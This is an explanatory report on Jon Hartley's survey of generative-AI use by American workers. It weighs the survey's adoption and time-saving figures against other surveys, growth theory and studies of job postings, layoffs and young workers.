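# Jon Hartley on AI, productivity and economic growth

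## Hartley's outlook and the comparison with earlier technologies

Jon Hartley is an economist who studies finance, labor markets and the macroeconomy. Since late 2024 he and several co-authors have run a recurring survey of American workers about generative AI, which produces text, images, code or other content in response to prompts. The survey has brought him into the debate over whether AI will speed up economic growth. The Economist's article *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* cites the survey's estimate that the share of workers using the technology rose from roughly 30% at the end of 2024 to 36% a year later.

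Hartley previously worked at Goldman Sachs Asset Management, the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund and the Bank of Canada. By November 2025, he was a doctoral candidate in economics at Stanford University, a policy fellow at the Hoover Institution (Stanford's public policy think tank) and a research fellow at the Civitas Institute of the University of Texas at Austin, according to his biography in the Volcker Alliance's *AI in Government* (2025). His July 2026 paper on generative AI lists his affiliation as the University of Texas at Austin.

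He also hosts *Capitalism and Freedom in the 21st Century*, an interview podcast named after Milton Friedman's 1962 book. The Hoover Institution produces it through an economic policy working group chaired by the economists John Taylor and John Cochrane. Early guests included Cochrane and MIT's Daron Acemoglu, who has since become one of the best-known skeptics of large gains from AI.

### What Hartley has said about AI and growth

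Hartley gave his plainest statement at an online briefing on AI in government on 20 November 2025. He said the overall effect on the labor market was "still a TBD" and that AI was in "the early innings" of a long game. He saw no substantial effect yet on pay, job openings or the total number of jobs, though he mentioned research that had found small negative effects among young people. Yet he also said that workers who use generative AI for a task save about two-thirds of the time it would otherwise take. His "early innings" remark was about jobs and pay, and shouldn't be read as a forecast for GDP.

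Hartley has firmer views on growth in general. In the Hoover Institution's *AI, Tech, Industrial Policy, and Baby Equities* (2024), a podcast episode with the technology investor Brad Gerstner, he credits "liberal economic institutions" with much of the takeoff in growth in the 1700s and 1800s, and with much of America's lead over other rich countries since the financial crisis. He argues that technology comes from within the economy, because people invent things when it pays them to. His example is Canada, which was then planning to raise its capital gains tax, and where the founder of the software company Shopify was asking why he should stay. The Civitas Institute's *Jon Hartley* page lists two essays he wrote in the summer of 2025. The first is about the rapid spread of generative AI, and the second, from two weeks later, is titled "Full Business Expensing Is the Key to Growth". Expensing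 is the tax rule that lets a firm deduct the whole cost of an investment at once.

A month after the Gerstner episode, Hartley interviewed Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir, before an audience in Miami. In that conversation, the Hoover Institution's *Productivity, Innovation, and New American Golden Age* (2024), Lonsdale said that wages in American services were about $5 trillion, and that AI companies had already shown they could double productivity in work that accounted for $2 trillion of those wages. He estimated that scaling up existing AI would therefore free about $1 trillion of spending, and that better models might raise this to between $1.5 trillion and $2 trillion within ten years. Hartley neither endorsed nor disputed the numbers. He replied that the big winners so far were large firms such as OpenAI, Google and the chip maker Nvidia, which could afford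 the fixed costs of building the models, and asked whether a startup could survive against them.

Hartley does not compare AI with electricity or the computer in any of these remarks. The comparison that follows comes from other economists.

### A higher level or a faster rate

Labor productivity is output per hour worked. It can rise because workers get more equipment, or because they and their equipment are used better. Economists call the part of output that measured labor and capital do not account for total factor productivity, or TFP, and treat it as a gauge of efficiency and technology. Leaving aside changes in workers' skills, the two measures fit together like this:

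growth in output per hour = growth in TFP + (capital's share of income × growth in capital per hour)

If capital earns a third of income and firms raise the amount of equipment per hour of work by 3%, output per hour rises by 1% even with no change in total factor productivity. A data center boom can raise labor productivity in this way before AI has made anyone's work more efficient.

Lonsdale's figures make a good test of what a big productivity gain would do to growth. American GDP was about $29 trillion in 2024. If AI freed $1 trillion of labor, and the people concerned found equally productive work elsewhere, output would end up roughly 3.5% higher. Over ten years that adds about a third of a percentage point to annual growth, and then the effect stops. His upper range, $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion, would add between a half and two-thirds of a point a year, again for a decade. (Lonsdale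 invests in these companies, and his main evidence is the profit margin of one medical billing firm. Margins can rise for many reasons besides productivity.)

The most important distinction in this debate is between a one-time rise in the level of output and a lasting rise in its growth rate, and it does not show up in early data. In an economy that grows at 2% a year, a new technology might bring a one-time 10% rise in productivity, spread over ten years, or it might raise the growth rate to 3% permanently. In either case the economy grows at about 3% a year during the first decade and ends it about 10% richer than it would have been. After fifty years, it is still 10% richer in the first case but 63% richer in the second.

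### Light bulb, dynamo, microscope

Which of these paths a technology follows depends on its type. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025), a paper by economists at the Brookings Institution and the Federal Reserve, uses three old inventions to distinguish the possibilities.

The light bulb let people see better at work and have fewer accidents. Productivity grew faster while workplaces were buying bulbs. Once every workplace had them, the extra growth ended, but productivity stayed at the higher level.

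The electric dynamo turns mechanical energy into current, which wires carry to a motor somewhere else. Older factories ran their machines from a central source through a set of belts, so the first benefit of electricity was simply that it wasted less energy. The larger benefit came from the freedom to put machines wherever the work required and to redesign the factory around them. Economists call such an invention a general-purpose technology: it spreads widely, it keeps improving, and it prompts further inventions, each with a light-bulb effect of its own. These overlap, so the faster growth lasts longer. (The "GPT" in ChatGPT stands for something else, "generative pre-trained transformer".)

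The compound microscope made research more efficient. Baily and colleagues call this kind of technology an invention in the method of invention. They say it can produce a sustained increase in productivity growth by increasing the supply of new ideas.

Thomas Edison was experimenting with electric light in the 1870s, and it took about fifty years for electrification to transform factories and city life. Factory owners could buy motors quickly, but to get the larger benefit they had to rearrange or rebuild their plants, and few were willing to tear down a factory that still worked.

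Computers took about as long to raise productivity. *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) points out that engineers had the transistor and the fundamentals of system design by the end of the 1940s, but the productivity surge that economists attribute to information technology came some fifty years later. In the 1980s the economist Robert Solow joked that one could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. *Employees using AI are working faster, but the economy isn't more efficient* (Bove, 2026) applies the joke to AI. Hartley made his baseball remark three years after the release of ChatGPT. On either timetable, the absence of a large economic effect by then is very weak evidence in any direction.

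The slowdown after the computer boom gets less attention than the boom itself. Syverson (2026), in *Understanding AI and Productivity*, puts American labor productivity growth in the 2010s at about 1.5% a year, roughly half its pace in the boom of 1995 to 2004. By that measure, the nine-year boom left output per hour about 14% higher than 1.5% growth would have. The core technology kept improving after the boom ended. Baily and colleagues compare two graphics chips, the kind of processor on which AI now runs: $349 bought 0.3 teraflops of computing speed in 2007, and $299 bought 15.1 teraflops in 2024. That is nearly sixty times as much computing per dollar, in a period when productivity growth was mostly poor. Although the computer is on every list of general-purpose technologies, its effect in the national statistics still looks much like that of the light bulb, a large one-time gain in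 productivity rather than a lasting increase in its growth rate.

The lists also have a weakness. Economists drew up the one that Baily and colleagues adapt, which runs from the domestication of plants to the internet, knowing how each case had turned out. Such a list can show that successful technologies often took decades to show results, but not how likely a technology with little to show after three years is to succeed.

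So the case for grouping generative AI with the dynamo has to rest on AI's own features. As evidence of diffusion, Baily and colleagues cite a representative Census Bureau survey in which about 17% of American firms used some form of AI in March 2026, and a McKinsey survey weighted toward large corporations in which 88% did in November 2025. As evidence that AI leads to further inventions, they point to programming assistants and to agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step jobs with little supervision. As evidence of improvement, they cite an estimate that the cost of training a model of a given size halved about every eight months through 2024. The case is reasonable, and all three trends support it.

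Their indicators for the microscope are harder to interpret. AI-related patents rose to 50% above their 2018 level, but they had reached that point by 2019, three years before ChatGPT, and a patent on an AI method is not the same as an invention made with AI's help. Another of their indicators counts the public companies that mention AI near words such as "research" or "discover" in calls with investors, around 60 a quarter, but executives' remarks are a poor measure of what AI can do in a laboratory.

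Baily and colleagues expect a "noteworthy" rise in labor productivity, though they call the range of plausible outcomes wide in both size and timing. The obstacles they name include the reorganization that most firms have yet to carry out and the chance that data center investment has run ahead of demand. They also note that earlier digital technology, including older forms of machine learning, is already part of the growth trend and that its contribution may be fading. This obstacle deserves more weight than they give it, because generative AI might have to replace that entire contribution just to keep productivity growth at its current rate.

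### Steady growth and weak links

Charles (Chad) Jones, a Stanford economist, makes a longer argument about the same worry. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) plots American income per person since the late nineteenth century on a scale where constant growth appears as a straight line. The line rises at 2% a year. Electricity, engines, semiconductors, the internet and smartphones all arrived during this period, but none changed the growth rate for long. The boom of 1995 to 2004 is hard to see on the chart.

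This could mean that great inventions do little for growth. Jones suggests another possibility, which he calls pessimistic, that growth would have slowed without them and that AI may be the latest great idea to keep the old pace going a while longer. The chart can't show which reading is right, because nobody has observed an America without electricity. If the second is right, AI could transform a great many jobs while GDP growth stays at 2%, which would make it hard to judge AI from GDP figures.

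Jones expects AI to have a modest effect, despite its power, because of what he calls weak links. Most production needs many tasks to go right, and the worst-performing one limits the whole. The standard example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because cold weather had made a rubber seal brittle. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a summary of Jones's essay by the managing editor of the journal that published it, gives his comparison from computing: a desktop machine today has about 100 million times the power of the best computers of the early 1970s, but its owner is plainly not 100 million times more productive.

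Americans spend about 2% of GDP on software. If AI made all software free and unlimited, the labor and capital that now produce it could move to everything else, and output there would grow by about 2% (1/0.98). More software would not help after that, because the economy would be short of other things. The gains from AI become enormous only as the share of work that machines can do for almost nothing approaches 100%. Land, energy and political decisions are likely to limit those gains for some time.

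Jones and Tonetti, in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), put this into a model in which machines gradually take over tasks in producing both goods and ideas. Automating the production of ideas matters because the new ideas lead to further automation. When they fit the model to historical data and run it forward, growth accelerates over about 75 years, but output is only 4% higher in 2040, and 19% higher in 2060, than it would have been without the acceleration. The 2040 figure amounts to under 0.3 percentage points of extra growth a year from 2026, which would be very hard to see in real data. Syverson notes that labor productivity jumped and fell back during the Covid pandemic, probably mostly because the mix of people at work had changed. Swings like that are much larger than the extra growth in the model.

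Jones still expects AI to change the world far more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. He summarises the simulations by saying that growth could "explode — but slowly!"

The model depends on the assumption, which may be wrong, that machines and people are perfect substitutes within each task. A task that machines cannot yet do therefore advances only as fast as people do. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, a reply from March 2026, Coey asks what would happen if people and machines did the bottleneck tasks together. Better AI would then make the people doing those tasks more productive, and the weak links would hold growth back less. Coey concedes that proposing such a change is far easier than building the model. But Hartley reports that the workers in his survey mostly use AI to complement their own work, which is close to what Coey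 proposes.

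## What workers report about AI use and time saved

The survey behind Hartley's remarks began in December 2024. He runs it with Filip Jolevski of the World Bank, Vitor Melo of the research organisation RAND and Brendan Moore of the University of Michigan. *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) describes the six quarterly waves they had completed in the United States by March 2026. Of the 25,146 people who answered, about 7,500 used generative AI at work.

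The respondents come from Dynata, a company that keeps a large panel of people willing to take online surveys. The researchers drew names from the panel at random, excluded anyone under 18 and included attention checks, such as an item that reminds people that grass is green and then tells them to choose purple. They weighted the answers so that the mix of ages, education levels and races matched that of working people in the Current Population Survey, the monthly government survey used to calculate the unemployment rate. This weighting can correct for a sample with too many graduates, but not for one whose members are more comfortable with software than other people of the same age and education. People who answer surveys online seem likely to be more comfortable with software, and if they are, the adoption figures are somewhat too high.

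Several of the questions come word for word from an older survey that Alexander Bick of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, Adam Blandin of Vanderbilt and David Deming of Harvard introduced in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024). The central one is "Do you use generative AI for your job?" Someone who asks ChatGPT for help once a month can truthfully answer yes. Only people who answer yes get the questions about hours, tasks and time.

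### Who uses AI at work

Hartley and his co-authors estimate that about 30% of American workers used AI by the end of March 2025, and that the share was in the mid-to-high 30s for the rest of that year. Hartley gave a figure of 37% for the end of September in a November 2025 briefing, as quoted in *Podcast appearances and mentions of jon hartley* on the podcast directory ivy.fm.

Higher figures from earlier drafts are still in circulation. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2025), in an earlier version called *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, reported that adoption rose from 30.1% in December 2024 to 43.2% in March and April 2025, and a later draft gave 45.9% for the summer. The 2026 version's figure for spring 2025 is about 13 points lower, most likely because of the weighting, which the paper explains in a note. The 2025 drafts showed adoption rising by about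 half in a few months, but most of that rise does not appear in the 2026 version.

AI use at work varied widely between groups. In the first wave, nearly 50% of people with graduate degrees used it, compared with 37% of those whose highest qualification was a college degree and roughly 20% of those with a high school diploma or some college. Adoption was about 20% among people with incomes below $50,000 and close to 50% among those with incomes above $200,000. The paper treats these incomes as workers' own earnings, but the survey question was about household income. Men were more likely than women to use AI at work (38.0% versus 27.8%).

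The team also ran comparable surveys in 13 other countries. In Italy, Canada and Japan, less than a quarter of the workforce used generative AI in 2025. The United States, Ireland, the United Kingdom and Australia were in the top group, at about 40% or more.

Users report spending a median of five hours a week with AI. A third use it every weekday, but most report fewer than 15 hours a week.

### How long a task takes

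To measure time saved, the researchers ask users to recall the most recent task they used AI for at work. Users report how many minutes it took, then estimate, in hours and minutes, how long the same task would have taken without AI.

Workers surveyed in December 2024 reported large time savings from AI. *Productivity gains from using AI* (2025), a repost of a chart by Niccolo Conte of the publisher Visual Capitalist, lists average times for 18 kinds of task. Writing took 25 minutes with AI and 80 without, programming 33 instead of 129, and technology design 39 instead of 142. The simple average across all 18 is 31 minutes with AI and 102 without, a saving of 70%, which is close to the two-thirds that Hartley cited in November 2025. The chart's stated sample of 4,278 respondents is the entire first wave of the survey. At 30% adoption, only about 1,300 of them used AI at work and could have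 answered the questions about time.

An economics blog post, *Survey evidence on the labour market impacts of generative AI* (2025), calls these data "very fishy". In the data, almost every task takes between 25 and 39 minutes with AI, from writing to maintaining equipment, and "repairing" has one of the largest time savings. Relative to their average, task times vary less than half as much with AI as without it. The post suggests that people anchored their answers on 30 minutes.

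The questionnaire, which Hartley and his co-authors published in 2026, suggests another possible cause. Workers tick any number of 35 kinds of task for which they use AI, then give one pair of times for their latest task without being asked which kind it was. If the researchers counted each pair of times under every kind the worker had ticked, a person who ticked both writing and repairing would have added the same minutes to both, making their averages more alike. In that case the overall average could still be sound, but the differences between tasks would mean very little.

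The researchers also flag any answer in which the task would have been quicker without AI. Some of those answers will be mistakes, but others will be true because AI sometimes wastes people's time. Dropping them all would raise the average saving.

The July 2026 version keeps the time-saving result in two appendix charts, which show how many minutes tasks take with and without AI and the gain for each task. The main text gives no figure for time saved. The abstract listed "efficiency gains" among the paper's estimates in 2025 but now concentrates on workers' fear of losing their jobs. Hartley and his co-authors have not withdrawn the estimate, but anyone quoting a number for it has to rely on the 2025 material or Hartley's remarks at the briefing.

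### From task time to output

The following calculation, which neither Hartley nor his co-authors have published, illustrates what a two-thirds time saving would mean for the economy if that figure were right.

Take a user with a 40-hour week who spends the median five hours on tasks done with AI. If AI saves two-thirds of the time, those tasks would have taken 15 hours without it. The other 35 hours are unchanged. The user therefore gets through what used to be 50 hours of work in 40, which is 25% more. If 37% of workers do this, and they are typical in their hours and in the value of what they produce, output across the economy rises by about 9%:

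extra output = share of workers who use AI × share of their hours spent with it × extra output in those hours

= 37% × 12.5% × 200% = 9.25%

A gain of that size would exceed all the growth in output per hour that official statistics show for the three years after ChatGPT came out. St. Louis Fed's *Generative AI, Productivity and the Future of Work* gives that growth as 1.6% in 2023 and 2.3% in 2024, and The Economist estimates about 1.9% for 2025, for a total of just under 6%. If AI had added 9%, everything else would have had to lower output per hour by about 3%.

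So at least one of the inputs is wrong or the saved time is going somewhere other than output, and probably both are true. Workers have to guess how long a task would have taken without AI. Experiments, which can time people with and without AI, find smaller savings. The Economist cites a 2023 study by Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang of MIT in which ChatGPT cut the time for writing tasks by nearly 40%, whereas the workers in Hartley's survey reported saving 69% on writing. Some of that difference may be real, since the models had improved by the end of 2024 and workers, unlike the subjects of an experiment, can use AI only for the tasks it does best. Still, a 40% saving would reduce the 9% in the illustration to about 3%.

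People also use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as writing a longer report or a third draft of an email. A worker's honest estimate that the report would have taken three hours by hand overstates the time saved if the worker would never have written it without AI, and the extra report may be worth little.

Workers can also easily leave out time spent checking the work. Someone asked "How long did it take you to complete the task" might not count the half hour a colleague spends the next day finding the errors.

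Workers may keep some of the time AI saves them. In an interview for the Hoover Institution (2025), Deming described a worker whose boss wants a memo in two days. The worker writes it with AI in two hours and goes to the bar. The worker is better off, but output won't rise until the boss learns that the memo takes two hours and starts asking for it that quickly. At the time, Deming said, about 40% of people reported using generative AI, but only 6% or 7% of firms had a formal policy on it, and many workers were using it "on the sly". His interviewer, the economist Steven Davis, recalled that whenever he found a faster way to stock grocery shelves as a young man, part of the gain went to his employer and part to working less hard.

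### A second American survey

Bick, Blandin and Deming's survey is the best check on Hartley's because the two share an adoption question and cover the same country. The researchers survey about 5,000 people aged 18 to 64 each quarter through Qualtrics, another online survey company, and copy much of the Current Population Survey's wording and timing so they can compare their sample with the government's.

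The two surveys differ on whether adoption has levelled off. Hartley and his co-authors say it plateaued in the second half of 2025, citing a fall in Google searches for "ChatGPT" and "Gemini". In Bick, Blandin and Deming's quarterly series, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (2026), adoption rose every quarter, from 31.0% at the end of 2024 to 40.7% a year later and 45.2% in the second quarter of 2026.

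The second series is more convincing. It extends later, and a steady rise over six quarters is hard to attribute to chance. Google searches are a poor measure of AI use, since people who use ChatGPT every day have little reason to search for it. Hartley's survey also includes people over 65, who probably use AI less, though that could explain a lower level of use more easily than a plateau.

Use per person has grown much less. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, find that people who use AI at work have spent about the same average number of hours per week using it since late 2024. They call adoption "widespread but shallow". In four out of five occupations, more than 20% of workers use AI, but for each of the roughly 2,000 detailed work tasks in a government database, at most 70% of the people who do the task use AI for it.

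They also find that whether a worker uses AI for a task depends more on the worker than on the task. The task alone explains about 11% of the variation in use. Adding who the worker is raises this to 44%, and age, sex, race and education explain little of the difference. Practice may be part of the reason. Users who had started at least six months earlier used AI for 0.4 more tasks than newer users, out of an average of 4.7 tasks in a job. Early users may just be keener, so the researchers also compare people in similar occupations whose other tasks are more or less suited to AI. An extra 10 points of AI use on a worker's other tasks goes with an extra 5 to 7 points on the task being studied. If this reflects learning, people should use AI more as they gain experience. That may already be happening, with a steady inflow of beginners holding the average down.

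To measure time saved, Bick and his co-authors ask AI users how many additional hours they would have needed over the whole week to do the same work without AI. Users choose from brackets that run from less than one hour to more than four. Counting non-users as zero, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026) estimate in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* that AI saved 1.4% of all work hours at the end of 2024 and 2.2% in the second quarter of 2026.

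The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, from the St. Louis Fed's data service, also reports that workers used AI in 6.3% of all work hours in that quarter. This figure makes it possible to compare the two surveys, using the illustration above for Hartley's.

| | Illustration from Hartley's figures (2025) | Bick and colleagues (second quarter of 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all work hours spent with AI | 4.6% | 6.3% |
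| Hours of work that one hour with AI replaces | 3 | about 1.3 |
| Time saved on a task | about 67% | about 26% |
| Extra output if no saved time is lost | about 9% | 2.2% |

The surveys give fairly similar figures for how much work people do with AI. Almost all of the difference in the bottom row comes from the question about time saved. A time saving of about a quarter is much closer to the experimental results and is the more believable of the two estimates.

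The estimate of time saved may be somewhat low, because a worker who saves ten hours a week can only tick "more than 4" in Bick's survey. This limit will matter more as AI improves. The Economist notes that the latest models can work for hours with little supervision, and a person who hands over a job of that kind may spend ten minutes with the software and save a day. So far, though, the average saving per user has barely changed. In the interview, Deming put it at 5.4% of users' hours, or a little over two hours in a 40-hour week. Dividing the 2.2% of hours saved across all workers in mid-2026 by the 39.2% of workers who had used AI in the previous week gives 5.6%. Nearly all the growth in total time saved has come from more people using AI rather than from each user saving more.

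Bick and his co-authors have also put their early figures into an economic model, which Deming compares to the formula behind Acemoglu's growth forecasts. According to the St. Louis Fed, they estimated a potential productivity gain of 1.1% by the second half of 2024, relative to 2022. The gain is "potential" because workers may not use the time they save to do more work, as in Deming's example of the worker in the bar.

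### Pay and hours in Denmark

Both American surveys depend on what workers say. In Denmark, researchers can link survey answers to government records of each person's earnings and employer-reported hours, as Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) do in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*. They use difference-in-differences, which compares how outcomes changed in more and less affected groups after an event.

They find that AI chatbots have spread quickly. Most employers in the occupations best suited to chatbots have started initiatives to use them, workers report benefits, and many have new tasks that involve AI. Yet they estimate zero effect on earnings and recorded hours, both for individual workers and for whole workplaces. The estimates are precise. In an earlier version of the paper, the margin of error ruled out effects larger than 1%. Average time savings in that version were 3%, or roughly an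 hour a week.

A saving of 3% is about half what American users report to Bick and his co-authors, and far less than the 10 hours in a 40-hour week that Hartley's figures imply. If Danish users had been producing 25% more, it would be surprising if none of that gain had reached their pay.

The null result is weaker evidence against gains of a few percent. Employers set pay at most once a year, often for a whole grade of staff, so a worker could produce 3% more for some time without earning more. Recorded hours wouldn't change either if people filled the time saved with other work or a longer break. Only the extra work would raise productivity, and the Danish records don't show how people used the time.

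### How The Economist used the figures

In February 2026, The Economist examined whether AI was behind America's recent growth. It cited Hartley's adoption figures to support Bick's, which showed a rise from 31% to 41% over about the same year, but it did not use Hartley's estimate of time saved. For AI's effect on individual tasks, it used experiments and a review by Maria del Rio-Chanona of University College London and colleagues that found average productivity gains of 15% to 30% in real workplaces.

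The magazine estimated that AI had added between 0.25 and 0.5 percentage points to productivity growth over the past year. This can be reconstructed from the share of work hours involving AI, which rose from 4.1% in late 2024 to 5.7% in mid-2025. That is an increase of 1.6 points, and 15% to 30% of 1.6 is 0.24 to 0.48. The threefold speed-up in Hartley's survey is a 200% gain, so the same calculation would give 3.2 points, well above the 1.9% by which productivity grew in 2025 from all causes.

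The Economist called its own range "almost certainly too generous", because it assumes that workers use all the saved time productively. It also doubted that AI use contributed much to growth in 2025. Spending on data centers accounted for a large part of that growth, and tighter immigration policy had raised average productivity by removing workers from farming and construction, where output per worker is relatively low. In a survey by Ivan Yotzov of the Bank of England and co-authors, executives spent about an hour and a half a week using AI, and nine out of ten senior managers saw no measurable improvement in labor productivity.

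## Job postings, layoffs and workers' fear of losing their jobs

Output per hour can rise because workers produce more in the same hours, or because firms produce the same output with fewer workers. Both raise productivity, but only the first immediately raises GDP. If AI saves 2.2% of work hours, as Bick and his co-authors estimate, employers could in principle produce what they do now with about 2.2% fewer staff, which in the United States would mean some 3.5 million fewer jobs. GDP would then grow only when those people found other work. Fewer openings or more layoffs in the occupations best suited to AI would therefore be a sign that the time savings are real and that employers, rather than workers, are benefiting from them.

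In the July 2026 version of their paper, Hartley, Jolevski, Melo and Moore find no effect on job postings or layoffs that they can distinguish from zero.

### How the test works

The researchers start with an exposure score for each occupation, an estimate of how much of its work a language model could speed up. OpenAI and academic researchers produced the scores by rating the tasks on a government list. A task counts in full if a language model alone could halve the time it takes without loss of quality, and counts half if the model would need extra software. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, points out that authorizing drug refills gets the full score, although the company has never observed Claude doing this.

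Next, the researchers compare the scores with adoption rates in their own survey and find that a move from 0 to 1 on the exposure scale goes with an adoption rate 34 percentage points higher. They use this relationship to predict each occupation's adoption from its score, and they use the prediction in place of actual adoption. This is because a firm that is losing business may press its staff to use AI, and the job cuts that follow would then look like an effect of the technology.

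Predicted adoption is the exposure score converted into different units using Hartley's survey. The conversion makes the results easier to read but cannot change whether they are statistically significant.

The last step is a difference-in-differences comparison around the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, across 85 groups of occupations:

outcome = the occupation's usual level + the month's effect on all occupations + (effect of AI × predicted adoption, from December 2022 on)

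The job postings run from February 2021 to February 2025 and come from Lightcast, a company that collects advertisements from employers' websites and job boards. For layoffs, the researchers use Current Population Survey data through November 2025. The survey interviews the same people in consecutive months, so the researchers can count how many move from work into unemployment.

The result measures AI's effect only if occupations at every level of exposure would otherwise have followed the same path. That is a strong assumption for a period that begins during the recovery from the pandemic. Hartley and colleagues check it for layoffs and find that more and less exposed occupations moved together before ChatGPT, but they show no such check for postings.

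### What the estimates rule out

The left column below gives the main results. The right column gives a simpler version of the test, which compares the most exposed quarter of occupations with the least exposed quarter. The "largest" figures are the ends of the 95% confidence intervals.

| | Per ten points of predicted adoption | Most exposed quarter against least exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Change in job postings (standard error) | −2.7% (2.7) | −4.5% (3.6) |
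| Largest fall in postings the data allow | about 8% | about 11% |
| Change in monthly moves into unemployment (standard error) | +0.14 points (0.12) | +0.20 points (0.19) |
| Largest rise the data allow | 0.37 points | 0.58 points |

Economists usually treat an estimate as different from zero only if it is at least about twice its standard error. None of these four estimates meets that threshold, though all of them point toward fewer jobs.

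The paper describes the intervals as tight enough to rule out anything close to large-scale displacement, which is a generous reading. The data exclude a collapse in the most exposed occupations, but not a serious deterioration. In a normal month about 1.1% of workers move from a job into unemployment, so a rise of 0.37 points would increase that flow by a third, and a rise of 0.58 points by half. The most likely effects are much smaller.

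The 2025 version of the paper also reported an effect on pay. The blog post *Survey evidence on the labour market impacts of generative AI* pointed out that the paper's text described higher wages in more exposed occupations, while the coefficients in its tables were negative. The July 2026 version contains no wage estimate.

### What workers fear

The survey asks people for the probability that they will lose their job to generative AI in the next two years. The average answer is 20%, with 25% among people who use AI at work and 18% among those who don't. Answers vary widely, with 53% of non-users and 40% of users putting the risk below 5%, and a tenth of users putting it above 50%.

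The figures for all workers come from a single survey wave, in March 2026, because only people who used AI at work got the question in earlier waves. The interview also ends for anyone who has never heard of generative AI, so the figures may leave out the least worried people.

Hartley and colleagues cite a 2024 New York Fed survey in which workers put their chance of losing their job for any reason within a year at 13%. A 20% risk of losing a job to AI over two years is about 11% a year. Taken literally, AI alone would account for most of the risk workers reported from all causes in 2024. More likely, people give high answers when a survey names a particular threat, so the differences between groups are more informative than the 20% figure.

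Workers who use AI more are more afraid of losing their jobs. Among people of the same age, sex, race, education and broad occupational group, those who use AI ten more hours a week rate their risk of job loss 3.2 points higher on average. Among the less fearful users, 48.5% use AI for writing, compared with 33.9% of the more fearful, who more often use it for programming and technology design.

The paper's explanation is that people learn from experience what AI can do. Someone who uses it to polish a draft sees an assistant, while someone who watches it write a working program sees a possible replacement. This is plausible for programmers, but the rest of the evidence is untidy. Equipment maintenance is also among the tasks that fearful users report more often, and no chatbot can do that for them. Marketing agents are among the heaviest users of AI for writing, supposedly a low-fear task,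 yet those who use AI put their risk at 38%. (The survey reached only 14 marketing agents.)

The layoff data also end too early to confirm or refute workers' fears. They stop in November 2025, whereas workers answered in March 2026 about the period up to March 2028. The abstract says the fears "are not borne out", but the conclusion is worded more carefully and acknowledges that workers may be correctly forecasting losses that have yet to arrive. Hartley was also more careful in a thread about the paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *More optimistic results on AI and job markets*, where he wrote that substantial disruption across the labor market "is not yet visible".

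Fear of job loss can affect growth even if it proves mistaken. Earlier research cited in the paper found that workers who expect to lose their jobs change their spending before any job loss occurs.

### What the comparison can miss

The postings data end 27 months after ChatGPT came out, when about 30% of workers used AI on the job. The data miss the later rise in adoption that Bick and his co-authors measured, and nearly all the growth in the use of agents.

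The method also compares occupations with each other, a problem that a later end date would not solve. If AI had led employers to cut hiring by 5% in every occupation, the equation would attribute the whole fall to the month's effect on all occupations and estimate AI's effect as zero. Anthropic likewise acknowledges that its own study of unemployment would not attribute a parallel rise among all workers to AI. Spillovers are also a problem, because if people who can't find exposed work compete for other jobs, both groups do worse and the gap between them shrinks.

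The San Francisco Fed's *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior* studies employers instead of occupations. It reports no reduction in postings at firms or in industries that have adopted more AI. It adds that some occupations may still have lost openings if firms shifted their hiring to other kinds of work.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, Federal Reserve economists Ahn and Carollo (2026) try to estimate AI's total effect on unemployment. They calculate how the long-run trends in finding and losing jobs have changed for workers with different levels of exposure to AI, then add up the groups. They estimate that the natural rate of unemployment, the rate when the economy is neither booming nor in recession, has risen by about 0.2 percentage points since language models arrived, equivalent to roughly 340,000 people. They stress that the estimate is very uncertain.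 It also assumes that AI caused the change in trends, which could have other causes.

The choice of exposure score also matters. When Hartley and colleagues replace the original scores with Anthropic's, postings fall by 11% for every ten points of predicted adoption, a result that is statistically significant at the 1% level. They discount it because Anthropic builds its measure largely from what people use Claude for. If firms turn to AI when they are already trying to cut labor costs, occupations that were going to shrink anyway will score higher on such a measure. They nevertheless write in their conclusion that the null results hold with an alternative exposure measure, which is true of layoffs but not of postings.

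There is a case for taking the 11% more seriously. The original score doesn't distinguish tasks that AI helps with from tasks that it takes over. Anthropic's measure gives full weight to automated uses and half weight to uses in which a person and the model work together, so it is better suited to finding jobs that AI replaces.

*Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026), a Liberty Street Economics article by New York Fed economists, gives a better reason for doubt. It also combines Anthropic's measure with Lightcast postings, and it follows the gap between more and less exposed occupations quarter by quarter. Postings in the exposed occupations were already falling behind before ChatGPT came out, and the gap stopped widening after 2023, as more people started using AI. A before-and-after average would count much of that earlier decline as an effect of AI, which weakens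 the 11% result considerably. The earlier decline also suggests that exposed and unexposed occupations were already following different trends, which is a problem for any test that assumes they weren't.

### Young workers

The best-known evidence of harm concerns people at the start of their careers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, use records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. They divide occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, using the same original scores as Hartley, and follow employment from November 2022 to June 2026.

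Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs is therefore 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with the other groups (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). The shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and employment in the sample as a whole grew by 6%.

Employment of young people in AI-exposed jobs has fallen because firms have hired fewer of them, even though young workers have been leaving or losing these jobs less often than before. The decline is mainly in jobs where people use Claude to automate tasks. Base pay has hardly changed.

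These findings are compatible with Hartley's. A graduate who never gets hired doesn't move from employment to unemployment, so a measure of layoffs won't include them. Workers under 26 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and a 19% shortfall among a tenth of an occupation's workers lowers its total employment by under 2%. Hartley and his co-authors pool all ages and could not detect an effect that small.

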